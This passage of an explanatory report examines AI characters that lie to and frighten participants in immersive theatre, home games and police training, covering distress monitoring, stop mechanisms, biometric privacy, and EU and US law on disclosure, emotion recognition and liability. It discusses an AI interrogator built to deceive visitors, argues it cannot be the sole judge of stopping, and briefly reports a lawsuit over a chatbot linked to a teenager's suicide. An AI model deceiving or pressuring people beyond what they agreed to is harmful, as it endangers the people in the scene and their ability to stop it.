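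Using a stop word is a way of refusing, and pressure makes refusing feel rude, useless or dangerous. Makers of haunted attractions have noticed that some visitors freeze or obey every order, and others may forget the word. When a scene gets worse gradually, no single moment may seem bad enough to justify ending it, and a visitor may not want to ruin a friend's evening. Theatres have good reasons to teach stop words, but they can't assume that a visitor who hasn't used one is consenting.

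A threshold is a limit the operator sets in advance, such as a particular heart rate or distress rating. It still applies when staff are tired, and nobody can quietly raise it because the scene is going well. But a threshold based on sensors is subject to all the errors described above, so crossing it should alert a person rather than end the show. *Regression-Based Approach to Anxiety Estimation of Spider Phobics During Behavioural Avoidance Tasks* (2025) notes that relatively few studies have tried to predict anxiety from moment to moment with wearable sensors. An automatic stop makes more sense for an unambiguous sign, such as a visitor not responding when staff ask twice, outside the story, whether they want to continue.

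An independent monitor can interpret a raised pulse in light of what the visitor has just said and done. The monitor needs the authority to stop the scene without asking anyone and should have no stake in its success, unlike Zimbardo, who led the Stanford prison experiment while also acting as the prison's superintendent. Monitors can also get used to distress, and after watching 200 visitors cry, they may stop treating crying as a reason to check. Short shifts and written criteria might help prevent this.

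The AI character should not be the only judge of when to stop, because it is also trying to get a confession. Even if the character detects real distress, the visitor has little reason to trust its concern. An interrogator who asks "are you all right?" might be playing the kind officer, and a visitor who says no might expect the character to exploit the answer. A single badly written instruction could also make the character crueller and, at the same time, less likely to stop.

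The character can still help, as long as it can pause the scene but cannot overrule anyone else who stops it. The theatre could let the visitor, the monitor or the character stop the scene independently. It would then restart the scene only after the visitor tells a human they want to continue.

### Distress that starts later

Monitoring during the session can't detect distress that hasn't started. A visitor may leave in good spirits and later lie awake thinking about having named the friend. The debriefing itself may upset another visitor.

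The best time to follow up depends on what the operator wants to find. Messaging visitors that evening could reveal low mood, which lasted for hours in some people after the ball-throwing experiments on exclusion. The next morning, the theatre could ask about sleep. After a week, it could ask whether visitors still half believe the interrogator's lies and whether they feel differently about their friends. It may need to check again for unwanted memories after about three weeks, since some people who had watched violent film clips still had mild symptoms on day 20.

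Many people won't reply to follow-up messages. In the Barcelona study of virtual harassment, 11 of 60 participants answered a follow-up e-mail. If the 30 distressed visitors replied at the same rate, the theatre would hear from five or six of them, and perhaps fewer, because people who want to forget the show may not open its messages. Staff should therefore phone anyone who left early or seemed upset at a check-in, and give everyone a contact who will still answer weeks later. Follow-up is also one of the few ways a theatre can find distressed visitors its detector missed.

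### Privacy and more effective scares

Sensors that measure sweat collect information that visitors can't choose to withhold, unlike their answers to an interrogator. Melhart and colleagues warn that players often don't know what games infer about them, and that the law protects inferred emotions less clearly than the data players provide. A record of stress could affect a police recruit's career if the wrong people saw it, and European law restricts emotion recognition at work. Staff can ask "do you want to carry on?" and record almost nothing, so an operator who wants sensors should first show that they identify distressed people whom staff would miss by asking. A wristband could then alert staff without storing the pulse data that triggered the alert.

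The signals used to detect distress can also be used to make a game more frightening. *Can You Keep Calm?* (2025) describes *Caroline*, a horror game that adjusts its difficulty to the player's heart rate. It also describes an experiment in which researchers improved players' experience of *Half-Life 2* by changing its horror elements according to biometric data. *HeartFortress*, a game covered in *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (2026), slows its enemies when the player's heart rate is high, but sends more of them when skin conductance suggests that the player is calming down.

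Designers can reasonably argue that such games keep players near the level of fear they enjoy most, but a calm reading may be wrong. The sensors in Kaya's study classified half of the psychological stress as rest, and a game with the same error would send more monsters to a player who was already struggling. Melhart and colleagues also point out that an adaptive game can make good use of inaccurate predictions. Misreading a player's mood usually results in a badly timed monster, but the same error in a safety system may leave someone in distress, so a sensor that is accurate enough for a game can still be too unreliable for protecting people.

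Operators can reduce this risk by sending the readings only to the monitor, or by letting the character use them only to ease off. Visitors who want a monster that responds to their pulse can agree to that separately, but nobody should have to accept it to get safety monitoring.

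## What the law requires of operators

In the European Union and the United States, operators whose AI characters lie to people or frighten them in games, shows and training must follow broader laws on AI, companion chatbots, injury, employment and personal data. Neither has a law specifically for such characters. Some of the broader laws took effect in August 2026, and others start on 1 January 2027.

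### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned a few uses of AI since February 2025. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the two bans most relevant to AI characters. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers those that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely.

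An operator can break the first rule without intending to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The law firm Freshfields notes that significant harm includes psychological harm. But Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that there must be a plausible causal link between the distorted behaviour and the harm, so it is not enough that someone was unhappy after being lied to.

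The interrogator's lie about the friend is deceptive, and the theatre intends it to change what the visitor does. But giving a name in a play usually does little damage, and a few hours of shame would probably not count as significant harm. The theatre would be at greater legal risk if the character convinced a visitor that the arrest was real and the visitor was injured trying to escape. Exploiting a recent bereavement might also break Article 5(1)(a), although bereavement is not one of the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b).

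The European Commission's guidance allows ordinary games and training. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the bans do not affect AI games and learning applications unless they meet all the criteria for prohibition. It also lists simulated phishing for staff training among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm. A simulated suspect who lies to police recruits is similar, but calling a system a game or a course does not exempt it from the bans.

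### When a character must admit to being an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires openness about AI, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, legislators postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 but left Article 50 largely unchanged.

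Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marking to AI-generated sound, images, video and text, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this delay did not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

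The disclosure duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A theatre that builds its own AI interrogator is a provider. If it rents a finished character, the supplier is the provider and has to design the disclosure.

Under the Act, providers need not notify people that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exemption to cases with almost no doubt, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines apply the exemption to characters in a single-player game if no other person could be taking part and all players, including vulnerable ones, would recognise the AI. They do not apply it to realistic human avatars or voices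 in virtual reality.

The interrogator has a human face and voice, so the theatre should tell visitors before the scene that it is an AI. A line in the terms and conditions would not be enough. The Commission also expects reminders in some immersive settings where people may become distressed, and disclosure whenever someone asks what the system is. The interrogator could therefore keep lying about the plot but would have to answer truthfully if a visitor asked whether it was human.

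The Commission's advice about direct questions is awkward for *MIMESIS*, a horror game in which a creature copies players' voices. Players have agreed to be fooled, but the creature would ruin the game if it admitted to being an AI whenever a friend asked. The guidelines contain no explicit exception for deception that players have agreed to. The studio could argue that a clear notice before play is enough, but the advice makes that uncertain.

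The Commission also wants AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making purchases, to disclose whom they act for. This disclosure comes closest to covering a character that secretly serves a company's interests. But a player could learn which company runs a friendly innkeeper character without learning that the character is instructed to sell upgrades.

Consumer law applies earlier, when people decide whether to buy. Traders must describe a service's main characteristics before the customer is bound by a contract. The Commission thinks these may include the service's use of AI, even if the AI will be obvious later. The theatre should therefore mention the AI interrogator where it sells tickets.

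Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are outside the Act. This exemption would help researchers testing whether people can recognise an AI impostor, but not a company selling the same system as a party game. A public preview of a commercial show would not qualify just because the producers called it a test.

### The lighter rule for fiction

Article 50 separately covers deep fakes, AI-generated or altered images, sound or video that could falsely seem authentic. The Commission includes realistic depictions of invented people who could plausibly exist, so a fictional detective with a lifelike face may count. Operators must normally label deep fakes clearly, but in an evidently artistic or fictional work they may disclose them in a way that does not spoil the work.

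This lighter rule would let the theatre avoid a large label across the detective's face, but the theatre would still have to tell visitors that they are talking to an AI. The rule applies only if the fiction is evident to the audience. *Sanningen om Marika* presented a fictional disappearance in a current affairs debate. If a producer repeated this with AI-generated callers, the rule would probably not apply, because the Commission excludes ambiguous works and treats content that is both informative and creative as informative.

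If the theatre cloned the friend's voice and played a false confession through the wall, the visitor might reasonably think it was a real recording, so the theatre could not safely rely on the lighter rule. It would also need to respect the friend's rights over their voice and personal data, and a general warning that characters may lie would not count as the friend's permission.

### Monitoring the emotions of trainees

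The AI Act also restricts the sensors an operator might use to detect distress. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as voice, facial expressions or heart rate, so it does not apply to a program that looks for distress only in typed words.

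A police school probably could not use the safety exception to justify routinely monitoring recruits' distress with wristbands, even if it said the aim was to protect their health during stressful exercises. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. The school would need to show a specific danger to health and explain why an instructor could not simply ask recruits whether they wanted to continue.

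More promisingly, the same guidelines accept emotion recognition in role-play training, such as for teachers or actors, if the results cannot affect the trainee's evaluation or certification. A school relying on this should withhold the readings from anyone who grades recruits or decides on their employment. The allowance appears in the guidelines and not in the Act itself, so a court could disagree.

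An alarm that reports only a high pulse, without inferring an emotion, might fall outside the ban. Schools therefore have a reason to prefer this simpler alarm, as long as a person then asks the recruit what is wrong.

Theatres and home games are usually outside this ban, because their participants are customers. Their emotion recognition systems count as high-risk, and most of the resulting duties begin in December 2027. Operators must already tell people about the system before it starts. The Commission's example is a pop-up before a computer game that warns players the game records their faces to capture their emotions.

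### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

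California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. This definition probably excludes an interrogator that meets each visitor once and remembers nothing, but it may cover a captor in a home game who remembers the player for weeks.

California's law excludes a video game character only if it is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated subjects. A character playing a captor would fall outside the exclusion if it could respond to a player's suicidal thoughts, even if its designers never intended it to and its response was sensible.

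A studio covered by the law must tell users that the character is an AI if a reasonable person would think it was human. It must also have a procedure for preventing self-harm content and referring people to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that the character is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

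A New York law in force since November 2025 covers AI systems that remember earlier sessions or preferences, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain conversations about personal matters. The definition has no exception for games (New York State Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*). Operators must notify users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day. They must repeat the notice at least every three hours if the conversation continues (New York State Legislature, *Section 1702*, 2025).

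A much stricter New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers generative AI systems that give ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. For users under 18, it prohibits output suggesting that the system is a human character, even a fictional one. It also prohibits emotional appeals, claims to be an authority figure, and reuse of personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier.

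The interrogator would break several of these rules with a 17-year-old visitor, because it plays a human police officer with authority over the visitor. The bill has no exception for games or theatre. An operator must check that a user is an adult before offering these features, so it cannot avoid the bill by never asking visitors' ages. A user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at least one way of checking must not rely on government identification. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

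Another New York law, which takes effect the same day, is more lenient toward game characters. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539* applies to certain online platforms used by minors and excludes characters confined to a game's fiction, as long as they do not start or sustain conversations about the user's real life or emotional state. A villain who asked whether a frightened player was all right could lose that exclusion. Studios can avoid the problem by having a person or separate program ask. However, the exclusion would not protect the villain under the stricter law.

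Other states have addressed some of the tactics used by companion apps. Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the law restricts asking minors to make purchases supposedly needed to maintain a relationship with the AI. Tobey and colleagues add that providers in Washington must prevent companion chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Connecticut goes further for minors by forbidding companies to offer them a chatbot that could foreseeably engage in specified harmful interactions.

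These laws mostly protect children and people at risk of suicide. Tobey and colleagues found that several also require procedures for other harms, such as severe emotional crises, but those procedures may not apply to a visitor who is terrified but not in crisis.

### Injury claims and the limits of waivers

An injured participant can sue for negligence by showing that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the injury. Under a doctrine called assumption of risk, courts in the United States often reject claims about risks inherent in an activity people chose to join.

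In *Griffin v. The Haunted Hotel* (2015), the California Court of Appeal ruled for the operator of a haunted trail in San Diego, reasoning that being frightened, running and falling is an inherent risk of a haunted attraction. Scott Griffin had passed what he thought was the exit when an actor chased him with a chainsaw that had no chain. Griffin ran, fell and injured himself.

The false exit mildly deceived visitors about whether the show was over, and the court accepted this as part of the entertainment, a more permissive standard than that of research ethics. But Griffin had bought a ticket to be frightened, was still on the trail, and was suing over a fall. The case does not establish that an interrogator may keep telling a visitor that a real arrest is under way, or ignore a request to leave. An operator can still be liable for acting recklessly or increasing the risk beyond what is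 inherent in the show.

Intentional infliction of emotional distress is another possible claim. American courts generally require extreme and outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly causes severe distress. The interrogator is supposed to upset people, so the argument would mostly be about whether its behaviour was outrageous and what the visitor had agreed to. A visitor who knew that the character would shout and lie has a weak claim on both points. The claim is stronger if the visitor begged to stop or the theatre falsely told them that the fiction had ended.

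An English court has ruled on a lie much like one about a friend. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a man told a woman as a joke that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. She became seriously ill from the shock and won damages. In *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that such a claim requires conduct without justification or reasonable excuse, an intention to cause at least severe distress, and physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. Mrs Wilkinson had not agreed to be lied to, but a visitor's consent to lies in a play could supply an excuse.

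Courts are still working out how to apply injury law to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let much of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the character had caused the death or what a safer design would have required.

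Waivers protect operators less than many expect. In California, a waiver generally cannot excuse gross negligence, fraud or deliberate injury. New York invalidates negligence waivers at many recreational venues that charge admission, and its new chatbot law invalidates contract terms that waive liability for violating that law. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot use a consumer contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury, including mental harm, caused by its negligence.

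Visitors can normally withdraw consent to rough treatment, and an operator who ignores a clear refusal may face claims for assault, battery or false imprisonment, whatever the visitor signed. Former participants at McKamey Manor, an extreme haunted attraction in Tennessee, have accused its owner, Russ McKamey, of continuing after they asked to stop, which he disputes. In 2023 Tennessee's attorney general opened a consumer-protection inquiry, which is not a finding of wrongdoing, into whether participants could withdraw consent and see the waiver in advance.

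### What employers owe trainees

A 1989 EU directive, implemented through national laws, requires employers to protect workers' health and safety in every aspect of their work. Before a training course with a violent AI character starts, employers should assess its psychological as well as physical risks. The general duty does not specify a stop word or a debriefing, so employers have to decide which precautions the risks call for.

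American federal law gives weaker protection against psychological harm. Its general workplace safety duty covers recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. Injured workers usually claim through workers' compensation instead of suing their employer for negligence, and states differ on whether that system covers a mental injury without a physical one. Some states let workers sue if their employer intended the harm.

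The settlement over the unannounced shooting drill at Michigan's Hawthorn Center shows that such a drill can be very expensive, but it sets no legal precedent. An employer planning a simulated attack cannot infer from it that a court would approve a less realistic version, or that every frightened employee would win a similar amount.

An employer's liability can also depend on what it knows about a trainee. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that an employer may usually assume that employees can withstand the normal pressures of a job, unless it knows of a particular problem or vulnerability. A police school that records a recruit's panic and then repeats the exercise unchanged would find it harder to argue that a later injury was unforeseeable. Ignoring obvious distress would not protect the school, because courts also consider what it should have noticed.

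### Recordings, pulse data and the right to a transcript

European data protection law applies to recordings and transcripts of a participant, and to pulse readings linked to that person. Information that reveals someone's health gets stronger protection, and explicit consent is one of the legal grounds for using it. An inference that a participant is having a panic attack could easily count as health information. The theatre should collect only the data it needs, explain why, and delete it once that purpose is met. It may also have to formally assess the privacy risks.

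Consent is a weaker legal ground for monitoring employees, because a recruit may fear the consequences of refusing. A police school therefore needs another legal ground for monitoring recruits, or must ensure that they can refuse without consequences. Complying with data protection law would not make a prohibited emotion recognition system lawful.

In the United States, protection of health data depends heavily on the state and the setting. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and does not normally apply to a theatre or game studio. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers consumer information such as vital signs and bodily measurements, but excludes people acting as employees. A theatregoer in Washington could therefore have rights over data from a wristband that a police recruit wearing the same device would lack.

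### The interrogator as a show, a home game and a police course

| Legal question | Theatre show | Home game | Police course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling participants about the AI (EU) | Notice before the scene and a truthful answer if asked | Possibly obvious in a single-player game; otherwise a notice | Possibly obvious to recruits after a briefing, but a notice is safer with realistic avatars |
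| Inferring emotions from pulse, face or voice (EU) | Lawful with notice and a basis in data law; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Same as for the show | Generally unlawful, with a possible route for role-play that cannot affect grades |
| California's companion chatbot law | Unlikely to apply to one session without memory | May apply if the character builds a relationship and can discuss subjects outside the game | Unlikely to apply to a short exercise without a continuing relationship |
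| New York's rules for minors from January 2027 | Probably require age checks | Probably require age checks, with no game exception | May require age checks, since the exception for internal use refers to business entities |
| Claims for injury | Visitors accept inherent scares, but not recklessness | Depends on the design, warnings and cause of harm | Often go through workers' compensation in the United States |

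The police course has the strictest rules on emotion recognition because recruits are less free to refuse. The disclosure rules may be easier to meet there, since an instructor can explain the simulator to everyone beforehand. The AI Act's law enforcement exemption would not apply, because it covers systems that detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, and a training simulator does none of these.

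The home game may need the most changes between states. An AI captor that plays a human and pleads with the player could be lawful for a 17-year-old in one state but unlawful in New York from January. The studio could offer teenagers a character that is openly a machine, but it would still have to remove the emotional appeals and any claim to authority. Restricting the game to adults might be simpler, although the studio would then need reliable age checks.

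### No general duty to debrief

Outside research, none of the AI or chatbot laws described here requires an operator to explain afterwards which of a character's statements were false. They also impose no general duty to ask participants how they feel, wait until they are calm or contact them a week later. The disclosure rules would require the operator to tell the visitor that the interrogator was an AI, but not that the friend had kept quiet.

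Negligence law might fill part of this gap. If the theatre knows that a visitor still believes the police are looking for them, and lets that visitor drive home in a panic, a court could find that staff should have intervened. The claim would be much weaker if the visitor merely felt ashamed or trusted the friend a little less. Employers have a wider responsibility for trainees' health, but even they have no fixed debriefing procedure to follow.

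European data protection law offers an indirect remedy by letting people request a copy of their personal data. A visitor could use this right to get a transcript of the interrogation, if the theatre still had one. The transcript would show every accusation the character made, but the theatre would not have to mark which ones were lies.

An operator can take on a stronger duty by making a promise. If the theatre advertises a private conversation with staff after every performance, customers can hold it to that promise under contract and consumer law.
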